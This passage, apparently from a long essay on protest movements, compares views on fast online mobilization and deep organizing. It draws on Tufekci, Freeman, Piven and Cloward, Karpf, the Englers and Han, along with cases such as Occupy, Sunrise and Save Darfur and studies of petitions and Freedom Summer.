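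Government officials later told Tufekci that having no counterpart to negotiate with had frustrated them but had also given them a chance to shape events. Protesters moved to forums in neighbourhood parks, which produced few decisions and gradually lost ordinary participants. The park survived, at least temporarily, and the ruling party won two major elections within a year.

Tufekci uses the term "tactical freeze" for a movement's inability to change tactics after its first rapid growth. The members have no way to agree on anything beyond the slogan or occupation that first brought them together, so they keep returning to it. In Egypt, activists spent two years trying to fill Tahrir Square again, and when Tufekci asked them what else they could do, they almost always came back to Tahrir.

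Occupy Wall Street froze similarly. It began with an email from a Canadian magazine to 90,000 subscribers, and in September 2011 protesters camped in Zuccotti Park in New York. Protests followed in almost a thousand cities. The slogan "We are the 99 percent" helped make inequality a national subject, which Tufekci considers a sign of impressive narrative capacity. But one person could block a proposal at the movement's assemblies, and many participants thought even a council of delegates from working groups was too hierarchical. After the police cleared the park, the movement largely dispersed. Almost no politician had lost a seat because of it, and none of its ideas for taxing the rich led to substantial policy changes over the next four years.

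The Tea Party, a conservative American movement that began in 2009, complicates any explanation based on technology alone. It too grew quickly after a television clip spread online, and it had no official leader. About two months after the clip, more than half a million people attended its first big day of protest. Its supporters then learned the details of legislative procedure and challenged sitting Republicans in primary elections. At its height, the Tea Party Caucus had about 60 members in the House of Representatives.

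Tea Party supporters wanted politicians to represent them, while many at Occupy rejected representation. Wealthy donors also helped the Tea Party, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these beliefs. Still, the Tea Party shows that a movement can gather a crowd easily and build electoral capacity afterwards. Tufekci agrees that distrust of leaders is older than social media and goes back at least to the 1960s. In her account, online tools let people act on that distrust at a scale that would once have required leaders.

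### Leaders whom nobody chose

Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that a group that refuses to choose leaders usually gets some anyway. She was writing about the women's liberation movement, where many groups avoided formal structure in reaction to a society they found over-structured. Her central claim, in an extract in P2P Foundation's *Tyranny of Structurelessness*, is that any group that stays together for some time will develop a structure, whatever its members intend. If the group denies having one, a few friends may end up running it without answering to anyone, because officially they have no power. Psych Safety's summary of the essay, also titled *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, lists remedies such as delegating authority democratically, rotating tasks and giving everyone access to information.

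Some feminists and anarchists rejected Freeman's argument. *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), a reply in the anarchist journal Black Rose, accepted that she had written in good faith but called her essay "destructive in its distortion". Formal rules can protect an elite as well as restrain one. But a weaker form of Freeman's point still holds, because members can at least see who holds a formal office and try to vote that person out.

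In Freeman's day, the hidden leaders were people with the right friends. Tufekci finds that social media has changed this, and that they are now often people with many followers, whom journalists and governments treat as spokespeople. Wael Ghonim, who created the Facebook page behind the 2011 protest in Cairo, became one. Because he had influence but no mandate, other activists constantly attacked him in public, with no procedure on either side for settling the argument. He left social media for two years and told Tufekci that criticism from his own side had been harder to bear than standing up to the military.

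In *If We Burn* (2023), a history of the mass protests of the 2010s, the journalist Vincent Bevins argues that leaderless protests can create a power vacuum but cannot fill it, so the advantage passes to groups that are already organized. Events in Egypt fit this argument. Many of the young activists from Tahrir boycotted the first elections after Mubarak fell, and the Muslim Brotherhood won. In 2013, the army seized power, citing a large protest against the Brotherhood as justification.

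A campaign for a new law faces a milder version of the same risk. If public alarm about AI led a legislature to act within a month, companies that already had lobbyists and a draft bill could decide most of what the law contains, even though protesters may have created the opportunity.

### What an official can learn from a full square

Most protests do not directly force anyone to do anything. Tufekci treats them as signals of what a movement could do next, such as defeating a politician or shutting down a city. A signal is more convincing if a weak movement would struggle to fake it. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a lion shows that it could probably outrun the lion too, because leaping takes strong legs. The leap would show less if gazelles could jump that high without strong legs, just as a protest shows less about a movement's capacity if online tools make it easier to organize.

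The sociologist Charles Tilly identified four qualities that movements try to display. Commons Library's *what is a social movement* gives a definition by Tilly and Sidney Tarrow that lists them as worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Easy online coordination mostly increases numbers. The protesters at Gezi also showed commitment by staying through tear gas, and they seemed united while their only demand was to save the park. Their unity broke down when they had to respond to a government offer. A government has less reason to fear a movement that it can split with an offer.

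The four qualities seem to matter to bystanders. Across the three online experiments in *How Tilly's WUNC Works*, people's ratings of a movement on these qualities helped predict whether they would take part. Officials may weigh the qualities differently, because they are deciding whether to give in rather than whether to join.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less informative a signal can become. An official thinks a new movement has a 10% chance of being strong, meaning it could keep up the pressure for years. Strong movements fill the main square 80% of the time. Weak movements filled it only 5% of the time when doing so took months of work, but they fill it 40% of the time now that anyone can gather a crowd online. The table applies these figures to 1,000 new movements, of which 100 are strong and 900 are weak.

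| | Crowds are hard to gather | Crowds are easy to gather |
|---|---|---|
| Strong movements that fill the square | 80 | 80 |
| Weak movements that fill the square | 45 | 360 |
| All movements that fill the square | 125 | 440 |
| **Chance that a movement that fills the square is strong** | **64%** | **18%** |

When crowds are hard to gather, a full square raises the official's estimate that the movement is strong from 10% to 64%, which is a good reason to negotiate. When crowds are easy to gather, the same turnout raises the estimate only to 18%, and the official may prefer to wait for the protest to end. Strong movements suffer, though they are as strong as before, because the official can no longer tell them from weak ones.

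When a movement tries and fails to fill the square, the failure is still informative. The estimate falls to about 2% if crowds are hard to gather and about 4% if they are easy to gather. Easy coordination therefore makes a large protest much less impressive without doing much to excuse a small one. A pause group that gets two dozen people to a rally will look weak, at least if the official believes the group was trying to attract thousands.

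A movement can respond by doing things that weak movements still find difficult. Tufekci gives the example of holding large rallies in hundreds of districts where politicians might lose their seats, which shows where the voters are as well as how many came. Online actions can also be difficult in this way. Posting criticism of the government under one's own name in China can be riskier, and so more convincing, than joining a legal march in New York.

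Tufekci applies this reasoning to the February 2003 protests against the invasion of Iraq, when millions marched in almost 600 cities. President George W. Bush said he would not decide policy "based upon a focus group", and the invasion began a month later. In her view, the marches did not reflect much capacity, and those in power had judged them correctly. But Bush might have gone ahead regardless of the marchers' capacity. Tufekci also notes that Richard Nixon won re-election by a landslide in 1972 after years of huge protests against the Vietnam War. Activists had to organize those protests laboriously, without the internet, so such preparation does not guarantee that a government will listen, or that voters will punish it if it doesn't.

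### Repression and the advantages of having no leader

Many of these movements may have failed because governments suppressed them. The police drove protesters out of Gezi Park and Zuccotti Park. After the coup in Egypt, the new military government killed more than 600 people at a single protest in Cairo, which no voting procedure would have prevented.

Tufekci accepts that repression is crucial to whether movements succeed, but argues that movements nearly always face it and that those able to change tactics are more likely to survive. The civil rights movement endured far more violence than Occupy did, over decades, and moved from boycotts to sit-ins, freedom rides and marches. This reply is reasonable for Occupy but weaker for Egypt, where the state was willing to kill on a much larger scale. The civil rights movement is also famous partly because it survived, so a fair test would include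 well-organized movements that governments destroyed.

Tufekci's own book describes one such case, in which persistence and local organization were not enough without public attention. In 2008, residents of the Tunisian mining town of Gafsa, with trade unionists among their leaders, protested for months against corrupt hiring. The government jailed many of the union leaders and kept the story out of the news, and the protest collapsed. Tunisia had about 28,000 Facebook users around that time. By the end of 2010 it had two million, and when protests began in another town, pictures of them spread across the country and the president fled within weeks.

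Having no leader can also protect a movement, because the authorities cannot end the protest by arresting, bribing or killing any one person. During the 2011 uprising, Mubarak's government released Ghonim from custody and invited him and other young activists to the presidential palace, probably to find out what would buy them off. Ghonim could not have made a deal to end the protest even if he had wanted to, because the people in the square had never agreed to follow him.

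Tufekci agrees that this was an advantage at the time, but it became a weakness once Mubarak fell. When the army announced that he had gone and that a military council would rule, many experienced activists were alarmed. The protesters had no way to negotiate with the council, or even to decide together whether to stay. Most went home one by one over the next few days, and those who remained could not claim to speak for the rest.

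A movement could reduce this vulnerability and still be able to make decisions by electing several negotiators, replacing them regularly and requiring its members to approve any agreement. Arresting or bribing one negotiator would then achieve little. This works only if the members have accepted the procedure beforehand, and Gezi's protesters had no time to agree on one between the government's offer and the arrival of the police.

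The lack of leaders can also free people to try something new. In Spain and Greece, small groups broke away from leaderless protest movements and went into electoral politics through the parties Podemos and Syriza. They met a lot of resistance from other protesters, but nobody had the authority to stop them. Syriza led the Greek government by 2015.

Tufekci thinks a large protest now comes earlier in a movement's life, so she does not call the networked movements failures. The 1963 march followed years of organizing, while Occupy more or less began with its most famous protest. Many of Occupy's participants came back in 2016 to work for Bernie Sanders, who lost the Democratic nomination but ran a much stronger campaign than most people had expected. On this view, a young movement with a big crowd and no way of making decisions still has time to develop one, if it can keep enough of the crowd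 together.

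## The view that fast mobilization can succeed without deep organization

If Tufekci is right about young movements, a group that starts with a protest and organizes afterwards may not be making a mistake. Other writers go further. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought building an organization could deprive a movement of victories. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argue that networks of individuals can do work that once required organizations. Karpf has studied online groups that mobilize millions of people with a small staff, and the activist writers Mark and Paul Engler propose a way to keep people who join in a surge.

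### Winning by disruption

Piven and Cloward's *Poor People's Movements* (1977) is a history of four American protest movements: the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the 1930s, and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the book in Dissent, summarizes the book's lesson about the poor as "they win by mass defiance, not by the use of the regular political system".

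Piven and Cloward argued that poor people, who lack money and access to politicians, can still bargain by causing disruption. A factory stops if its workers sit down, and a landlord loses income if tenants refuse to pay. In their view, officials made concessions to end this kind of disruption, especially when they were unsure of winning the next election. Piven and Cloward also thought chances for mass defiance were rare, because it took something like the Depression to upset people's routines and convince them that their hardship was unjust, and no organizer could bring that about or make it last.

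If both claims are true, a movement has little time to act during a surge, and Piven and Cloward complained that organizers wasted it by collecting membership cards when workers went on strike and setting up building committees when tenants withheld rent. A formal organization also needs money and recognition, which often come from people who want the unrest to end, so its leaders have a reason to steer members away from street protest. Once the unrest subsides, officials and donors lose interest and the organization shrinks.

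Piven and Cloward had seen this firsthand in the National Welfare Rights Organization. In the 1960s, they urged activists to help every eligible family claim welfare, expecting the cost to push the federal government into guaranteeing everyone an income. The organization instead put much of its effort into recruiting dues-paying members, and it had dissolved before the book came out. Phenomenal World (2020), introducing an interview with Piven, calls the book's argument controversial, and not only among the organizations it discussed. The argument also contradicted resource mobilization theory, which explains a movement's success by the money, staff and members it can gather. According to P2P Foundation's *Social mobilization vs. the power of disruption*, that theory was dominant among sociologists by the early 1980s.

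A good reply is that defiance often depends on organization. The Montgomery bus boycott was disruptive, but it could hardly have lasted a year without its carpool. The Englers, interviewed in Karlin's *How to Create an “Ecology of Change” by Combining Movement Uprisings*, compare two later civil rights campaigns. In Albany, Georgia, protests began in 1961 and lasted more than a year. The police chief made mass arrests but avoided a confrontation in front of television cameras, and segregation stayed in place. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, the organizers chose their targets and planned how to escalate. When the jails filled, the police used dogs and fire hoses, and the pictures outraged the country. Both cities had mass defiance, so something else must explain why only one campaign won. Piven and Cloward could answer that a small planning team is enough, since they objected mainly to building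 mass membership.

Piven and Cloward's advice does not help a movement keep what it has won. In an earlier book, they argued that American welfare expanded in response to disorder and contracted afterwards. If a movement disbands after winning a concession, nobody is left to defend that concession when the contraction comes. Organizing does not guarantee a defense either, since the National Welfare Rights Organization did not last long enough to provide one. Still, the advice is much more useful during the weeks of a surge than in the years that follow. It also assumes that people can cause disruption by withdrawing their cooperation, which few supporters of an AI pause can do.

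### Messages in place of organizations

Bennett and Segerberg set out "the logic of connective action" in a 2012 article and a 2013 book. Cao (2016), reviewing the book in *W. Lance Bennett & Alexandra Segerberg, The Logic of Connective Action*, notes that its title closely resembles that of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson asked why anyone joins a campaign for something like clean air when people who stay home will breathe it too. He concluded that large groups usually need an organization that rewards people for contributing or puts pressure on them.

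Bennett and Segerberg argue that people can find contributing rewarding in itself when it means expressing themselves to friends. People could add their own stories of debt or a lost job to the slogan "We are the 99 percent" and pass it on without joining an organization or adopting its ideology. By sharing such messages, people can spread the word, recruit others and tell them where to meet, tasks that organizations used to handle. Bennett and Segerberg distinguish three types of action by how much organizations are involved.

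In *self-organizing* networks, people coordinate through online platforms, and established organizations are either absent or kept at a distance. Spain's indignados, who filled squares in dozens of cities in May 2011, did not want parties or trade unions to lead them.

In *organizationally enabled* networks, organizations stay in the background and provide tools and events, while participants choose their own words. Put People First, a coalition of more than 160 groups, held a march of about 35,000 people in London before the 2009 G20 summit. Its website invited visitors to write their own message to the leaders.

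In *organizationally brokered* action, organizations agree on a common demand and bring out their members to support it, using digital tools mainly to save money and time. The 1963 March on Washington is an example from before the internet. Leaders of several organizations negotiated even the wording of a speech.

Real campaigns mix these types. The October 2026 walkout, for instance, combined online sign-up with partner organizations.

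The theory explains how a crowd can form when hardly anyone in it belongs to an organization, but it is less helpful in explaining what the crowd can do next. A slogan that people interpret differently attracts more of them than a detailed demand would, but when a government offers half of what some of them want, they may find that they never agreed. Organizationally enabled networks have an advantage here because the organizations in the background can send someone to negotiate. However, the marchers may not feel bound by the result, since they came with their own messages.

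### Online groups with small staffs

In Karpf (2014), *Disruptive Hybridity*, an article adapted from the 2012 book *The MoveOn Effect*, Karpf describes what has changed as "organizing with different organizations" rather than organizing without organizations. MoveOn, an American group, began in 1998 with a petition asking Congress to censure President Bill Clinton and move on to other business. It kept the signers' email addresses and treated them as members. At talks about the book, Karpf would ask who received MoveOn's emails and then who was a member. Nearly everyone who had raised a hand lowered it at the second question, and Karpf would tell them that they were members.

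Online advocacy groups can mobilize very fast. On February 15, 2011, the governor of Wisconsin proposed to restrict collective bargaining by public employees, and thousands of union members occupied the area around the state capitol. Within 48 hours, online groups with no staff in Madison were reassigning people to the dispute, raising money and writing petitions. MoveOn collected 150,000 notes of support from its five million members in a few days. On February 27, a coalition led by online groups held rallies in every state capital, drawing 50,000 people in all. Democracy for America later hired 35 field staff for a campaign to recall Republican state senators.

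The bill passed anyway, and the recall elections removed two senators, too few to change control of the senate. Local unions had also brought out the original crowd. Wisconsin is therefore good evidence that an email list can get people to local events and raise money for months of work, but weaker evidence that it can win a campaign. Karpf argues that online petitions replaced an older form of armchair activism, posting a cheque to an advocacy group, and that critics should compare them with that rather than with the Freedom Rides.

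These groups also run tests to learn what their members will respond to. Suppose a group has 500,000 subscribers and wants signatures on a petition. It picks 20,000 of them at random and splits them randomly into two halves. Both halves get the same email, but with different subject lines. After a few hours, 300 people in one half have signed (3.0%) and 360 in the other (3.6%). Because the split was random, the halves should be alike in other respects. If the two subject lines worked equally well, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 50 tries. The group sends the better version to the remaining 480,000 people and, if the rates hold, gets 17,280 signatures instead of 14,400.

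A small group cannot learn much this way. With 1,000 people in each half, the same percentages would mean 30 signatures against 36, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. In *Analytic Activism* (2016), Karpf calls the minimum size needed to learn from such tests the analytics floor. The book also describes an analytics frontier, beyond which digital data offer little guidance.

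The test in this example measures one action over a few hours. It cannot show whether the 2,880 extra signers will come to a meeting, whether any of them could run one, or whether a legislator will care about their names. It also leaves out everyone who is not on the list. A group could run a longer test, for example by having volunteers phone a random half of its new signers and counting how many in each half are still active after six months. Analyst Institute's *A/B Online Testing Memo* (2018) suggests looking for tests with a "multiplier" effect, such as tests of ways to bring inactive users back. But political groups seem to use testing mostly for quicker results. *Testing, Testing* (2023), an analysis of 68 tests written up by American campaigners, found that most concerned emails and websites and measured fundraising or engagement. Campaigners may write up only some of their tests,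 and the others could be different.

In 2012, Karpf expected digital tools to make local chapters like those of Democracy for America cheap enough to spread. Instead, the group gave up its chapters, became more like MoveOn, and shut down in December 2022. In 2023, Karpf concluded that chapters are hard to start in many places at once and expensive to keep going. The Sierra Club's 2005 convention brought together 6,000 people, including 700 delegates, who made climate change the club's top priority. Karpf thought the event was vital until learning what it cost. Online donors will pay for a specific newspaper advertisement, but seldom for a convention.

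MoveOn's staff can act quickly because hardly any member can object. Karpf thinks this arrangement leaves MoveOn without "ballast", meaning committed local leaders who know one another. A city council cannot name a local MoveOn leader who will cause trouble at the next election if it breaks a promise. Members hear from the staff but not from each other. Karpf, one of the best-informed defenders of online groups, now largely agrees with Han on this point.

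### The Englers' plan for a surge

The Englers want both mass protest and lasting organization. *This Is an Uprising* (2016) argues that activists can learn to start and steer mass protests, which reporters tend to call spontaneous. In the book's conclusion, published as *We Need to Consciously Spark, Amplify and Harness Mass Protest*, they call starting and steering protests a craft and recommend hybrid organizations that can sustain a movement through several waves of protest.

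Before the public has heard of the movement, a small team agrees on its story (what is wrong and who can put it right), its strategy, and its structure, including what local groups may decide for themselves. The Ecologist's *Movement power* calls this step "frontloading". It is meant to solve the problem protesters had at Gezi Park, because people who join later accept an existing plan instead of having to agree on one in a crisis.

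The team then tries to trigger a surge. The Englers name three things that help: disruption, which makes a protest hard to ignore; sacrifice by the protesters; and escalation from one action to the next. A bold protest also divides people, so the team has to judge whether people who dislike the protest's methods will still sympathize with its cause.

The next step is absorption, which means turning people who arrive during a surge of attention into lasting participants. In *Need More People Power in Times of Crisis?*, Engler describes an exercise in which trainers ask organizers to imagine that ten people come to their office after a protest, few enough to meet individually. After a bigger protest, 200 come, and when the issue leads the national news, thousands want to help. An experienced organizer can mentor a dozen or two, so almost all the rest will drift away.

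Engler's solution is mass training, in sessions of a day or more that teach newcomers the movement's story and strategy and get them working in teams. The Serbian youth movement Otpor, which helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, ended a week of training by having recruits plan and carry out a small protest. By the time it had 20,000 members, it had more trouble finding free rooms than trainers. IfNotNow, a group of young American Jews opposed to US support for Israel's treatment of Palestinians, ran sessions in 14 cities with more than 300 volunteer leaders. At first, the group's growth was limited because its co-founder Dani Moscovitch travelled 20 to 25 days a month to lead sessions. It grew further by training volunteers to train other trainers.

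In a hypothetical movement, ten trainers working in pairs, with 50 people in each session, could train 250 people in a weekend and would need 12 weekends to train 3,000 newcomers. If each session also produced two new trainers, the movement could train 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people on successive weekends and reach all the newcomers by the fourth. But new trainers would have only a week to prepare, which is very little time. IfNotNow made its trainers rehearse each part three times and began preparing some sessions six to eight weeks ahead. A movement that starts looking for trainers when a surge of newcomers arrives will probably be too late.

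Attending a session is also not enough to prepare people to lead. Moscovitch found that people sometimes went home with a vision for the next five years but no idea what to do next month, so the group had to give them specific projects and coaching. At that stage, mass training needs the patient work that Han describes.

The Englers judge a wave of protest by whether it shifts public opinion and leaves the movement able to do more next time. By that standard, they rate Occupy higher than Han or Tufekci does. They credit it with helping to pass taxes on millionaires in several states and a homeowners' bill of rights in California. Those laws had other supporters, and it is hard to tell how many would have passed without Occupy.

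### What happened to Sunrise

The American climate group Sunrise Movement put much of this plan into practice. Its 12 founders trained with Momentum, an institute Paul Engler helped start. According to Sierra Club's *Varshini Prakash Has a Blueprint for Change*, they spent more than a year studying earlier movements and writing a blueprint before launching in 2017.

The surge began on November 13, 2018, when 200 activists sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the leader of the House Democrats, and demanded a Green New Deal, a programme of public spending on climate and jobs. Jaye and Lawrence, two of Sunrise's founders, describe the surge in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (2022). A week later, activists held more than 100 local protests, and in December 1,500 people joined a second round of sit-ins. The number of local chapters, which Sunrise calls hubs, rose from at most about 20 to hundreds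 by the spring. A New York Times survey in March 2019, cited in the student thesis *The Sunrise Movement’s Hybrid Organizing*, found 46% of likely voters in favour of the Green New Deal and 34% against.

Most of the 200 had been through a fellowship in which more than 70 young people lived together for three or six months, registering voters and confronting politicians. In *Understanding Sunrise*, Lawrence and Jaye doubt that the sit-in could have happened without the fellowship. A few dozen well-trained people set off the surge, so the episode supports Han's view as well as the Englers'.

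Sunrise also got better at absorbing new people. In autumn 2019, it found that online actions brought people in but did not help them start chapters. It borrowed the small-group model from evangelical churches and gave each group six meeting agendas, some short videos and a coach. Commons Library's *Sunrise Strike Circle* reports that 600 groups started and more than 300 became chapters. That is a high rate for people who had mostly arrived online, but it does not show how many chapters were still meeting a year later.

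Sunrise's founders had planned an enormous youth strike for late 2020, but by the end of March, Bernie Sanders' presidential campaign was failing and the pandemic had made gatherings impossible. Sunrise never again had a shared national plan. Some hubs took up local campaigns, but many dissolved. Jaye and Lawrence only partly blame the pandemic. In 2019, long-standing members were already finding the national days of action repetitive, and the leaders considered turning to local campaigns but decided against it. In hindsight, Jaye and Lawrence would have put more into local organizing while the movement was growing.

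They also had trouble deciding things together. Trainers told new volunteers, accurately, that hubs were free to make their own decisions, but said little about the steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, who directed the national campaigns, press work and money. This fits the pattern Freeman described. As donations came in, the paid staff grew from a dozen in 2018 to more than 100 in 2020, and volunteers had less and less say. Lawrence and Jaye now favour an organization whose members elect its leaders and vote on its strategy.

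The founders had agreed on their story and strategy in advance, as the Englers advise, but not on how thousands of later members could change them. This gap would have caused trouble even without a pandemic, though perhaps more slowly. Sunrise also tested only part of the Englers' plan. Jaye and Lawrence say it combined mass protest with election work but never adopted the methods of unions and community groups, such as McAlevey's structure tests. Even so, the founders count the climate law that Congress passed in August 2022 as Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, and the organization was still active enough in October 2026 to be a partner in the walkout.

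### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views want large protests, and none of them thinks a petition is worthless. They disagree about three things.

One point of dispute is whether small acts lead to larger ones. Han would expect few petition signers to do much more until another person asks them to, and Tufekci doubts that small acts teach people to make decisions together. Defenders of fast mobilization see signing as a first step, because it gives the group an address where it can send a bigger request or an invitation to a training session. The two sides disagree about how many signers take that next step when nobody has contacted them personally.

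Another question is whether fast growth makes a movement less likely to survive. Tufekci would expect a movement that grew slowly to cope better with a setback than one that drew equally large crowds quickly. Han sees a danger in growing faster than the group can develop leaders. The Englers expect every surge to fade but think a prepared movement can survive until the next one. Piven and Cloward would question whether survival is the right standard, since a movement that wins a concession and then disappears may have achieved more than one that lasts.

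The last question is whether a movement can build its structure during a surge or after it. Suppose 5,000 people join a group in a week. Piven and Cloward would have them disrupt something while they are still angry. A group like MoveOn would email them all and leave the decisions to its staff. The Englers would have settled the strategy beforehand and would now arrange training. Han would look for the few dozen who might lead and put them in charge of something. Tufekci would ask who can make a decision that the 5,000 will accept, and would expect this to be much harder to settle once a government has made an offer or sent in the police. The Tea Party built its structure after the crowds came, but the protesters at Gezi Park did not have enough time to do so.

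## What studies show about online actions, protests and staying power

Researchers have tested whether small acts lead people to do more, and have followed several fast-growing movements over time. They have hardly ever compared organizing and mobilizing directly, for instance by training members in some chapters and only sending requests to members in others. Most studies also focus on one outcome, such as turnout, how long a group lasted or whether a policy changed. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others, because large marches don't always produce lasting groups, and lasting groups don't always change laws.

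### The Save Darfur group on Facebook

In May 2007, campaigners against the mass killing of civilians in Darfur, a region of Sudan, set up a group on Causes, a Facebook application that let users join a cause, invite friends and donate. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) analysed the complete record of who joined, who recruited whom and who donated over the next 989 days. By the end, the group had 1,174,612 members and had raised $90,776, an average of about eight cents each.

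Some members had joined too recently to have much chance to act, so the researchers looked separately at the 1,085,463 who had joined at least 300 days before the record ended. Of these, 99.76% never donated and 72.19% never recruited anyone. Nearly all the donors gave only once. A small minority did most of the recruiting. Without the most influential 1% of members, and everyone they recruited directly or indirectly, the group would have lost 63% of its membership and 47% of its income.

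Members who found the group by themselves were more active than those who were invited, and their odds of donating were about three and a half times as high. Among invited members, the odds of donating were about seven times as high if the person who invited them was a donor. People tend to have friends like themselves, so donors may have invited friends who were already generous, and this difference doesn't prove that it matters who does the asking.

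Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". The donation figures support this better than the recruitment figures do. Only 0.24% of members gave anything, while postal appeals typically bring gifts from 2% to 8% of recipients, and the wider Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in one year. But almost 28% of members, or about 300,000 people, recruited at least one other person, a result most campaigns would welcome even if it took only an online invitation.

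The study cannot show whether joining the group made people more or less likely to do something else, because nobody knows what they would have done if the group had not existed. It also missed anything they did elsewhere, such as marching or writing to Congress. It does show that a huge group can have very few members who will do more than join. At the same rate of giving, a pause group with 100,000 online supporters would have 240 donors.

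People who sign a petition to create a group may not pay even a small fee to join it. J-PAL's *Mobilizing Group Membership* describes a new section of a scholarly association that had 214 members and needed 250 to remain active. The section's co-presidents had to write to 280 people who had signed the petition to create it but never paid to join.

### Experiments on token support

Experiments can measure what difference a small act of support makes because the researchers decide who gets the chance to perform it. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) ran such experiments for *The Nature of Slacktivism*, "slacktivism" being a disparaging word for support that takes almost no effort. They invited people to accept a poppy in honour of war veterans, sign a petition or join a Facebook group, either publicly or privately. For example, one group got a poppy to wear and another got one in an envelope.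 The researchers then asked for something more demanding, such as a donation or volunteer work.

People who had given token support in private helped more afterwards than people who had given it in public. Public supporters helped about as much as people who had given no token support. Kristofferson, White and Peloza argue that people who wear a poppy have less need to make a good impression by helping again, because they have already made one. Taking a poppy privately is more likely to make people think about their own values, which they can live up to by helping again. The difference was smaller among people who already felt close to the cause and among those the researchers prompted to think about how its values matched their own.

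Other experiments have had mixed results. Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to give money to a related charity. In an experiment by Cornelissen, people who could click a box to support UNICEF later thought up fewer slogans for it than people without the box, but were just as likely to buy a chocolate bar from it. Whether a small act leads to a larger one probably varies, since the first act can make people feel committed or feel they have done enough.

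All these experiments asked for the second act soon after the first, mostly on behalf of charities. None checked whether petition signers were running a local group a year later. The comparison of public and private support also leaves out how public support affects the people who see it. A person who posts a demand to freeze AI may become a little less likely to volunteer, but if two friends see the post and come to a rally, the group still gains. A group that wants to reach those friends and keep the person who posted involved could ask for the public post, then write to each person privately about why they made it.

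### How the request is made

Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, reported three experiments on whether people do more when an organization treats them as individuals. In the first, an organization campaigning for health-care reform emailed a petition to 3,750 members, whom Han had randomly divided into three groups. One group got a standard appeal. The second got the same appeal with a paragraph thanking them for sharing their thoughts in the past, and the third got a version that repeated what they had written in an earlier survey. In the first group, 3.7% signed, compared with 8.9% in the second and 11.0% in the third (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*).

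The second experiment asked new members to recruit three other people. Those whose email mentioned that they were new were three times as likely to recruit someone, according to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*. In the third, callers invited people who had been to one event to come to another. They first asked some of them how they had found the last event and what it had done for them. This conversation at least tripled attendance, though the two summaries give different figures. Magee reports a rise from 1.4% to 11.0%, and Commons Library reports a rise from 12.5% to 42%. They may be counting different groups, such as everyone on the list and everyone who answered the phone.

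These experiments come closest of the studies here to testing an organizer's habits against a mobilizer's. The phone call resembles an organizer's review with a volunteer after an event. But two of the three treatments were only a few extra sentences in an email. Nobody at the organization had got to know the recipients, and a group like MoveOn could send similar sentences to millions of people. The summary in Commons Library expresses some discomfort about this, because a group could use the wording as a trick without building any relationships. So the results are useful to mobilizers too. The experiments also concern one action at a time, and Han did not test whether the people who came to the second event went on to lead anything.

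The subject of a message also matters. In another experiment that Magee describes, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. For some recipients, they added a paragraph on how it threatened their health or the food they could buy. The added paragraphs made people more favourable to environmental causes but reduced petition signatures, one by 13% and the other by 15%. Levine and Kline suggest that thinking about a personal loss made people less willing to give time or money. A warning about human extinction might likewise raise concern in polls while lowering turnout. But extinction is not much like more expensive food, so the effect might be quite different. A pause group with a large enough mailing list could test this.

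### Who went to Mississippi

The most famous study of high-risk activism is about applicants to Freedom Summer, a project that brought volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to help Black residents register to vote. Local segregationists murdered three of the project's workers in its first days. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms, and in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) he compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew after agreeing to go.

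Applicants who went and those who didn't both strongly supported civil rights, so their beliefs did little to explain who went. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and were much more likely to have close friends who were going. Having only an acquaintance among the volunteers made much less difference. McAdam could check for close friends because the form asked applicants to name people who should be kept informed of their summer activities, and some of those people had applied too.

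The study somewhat supports the idea of a ladder from small acts to larger ones, because people with more experience were more likely to go. However, courageous or deeply committed people may have been more active from the start, in which case their earlier activity did not cause their decision to go. Friends who applied together may likewise have been alike in other ways. McAdam's sample also leaves out everyone who never applied, so it provides much less evidence about what makes someone willing to go than about what keeps a willing person from backing out.

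McAdam later traced more than 300 of the applicants and asked what they had done in the two decades since. According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, he again compared participants with people who had signed up but stayed home. Those who went to Mississippi were more active afterwards, and taking part predicted later activism better than the other factors he measured. The no-shows are a much better comparison group than the general public, though the two groups already differed before the summer. If the summer did change people, it did so through weeks of living and working together in danger. That experience is more like the months Sunrise's first activists spent living together than like signing a petition.

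### Why costly acts spread through several people

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, suggest why friends matter. News of a protest can spread as what they call a simple contagion, because hearing it once from one person is enough. If an act is demanding, risky or controversial, people may want to see several others do it first, which makes it a complex contagion. Ten messages from the same friend would not be enough, because they come from only one source.

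"Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties" gives four reasons why people might need prompting from several sources before they join a protest. A strike or protest is more likely to be worth joining once others have joined. A surprising claim is easier to believe from several people. An unusual act seems acceptable when friends take part, and excitement builds when people are together. In the paper's mathematical model, a single acquaintance in another town can pass on news of a protest but cannot get people there to join. Participation spreads only if there are several connections between the two towns, which the paper calls a wide bridge.

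Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested part of this theory with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies were also connected to one another. In the other half, the connections were random, so buddies rarely had buddies in common. One person in each network sent the first invitation to register for a health forum, and whenever someone registered, each of their buddies got an email.

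After three weeks, the behaviour had reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second message from a different buddy, and slightly more likely again after a third, but further messages had no detectable effect. Centola repeated the comparison six times. Because he assigned people to networks at random, the shape of the network almost certainly caused the difference.

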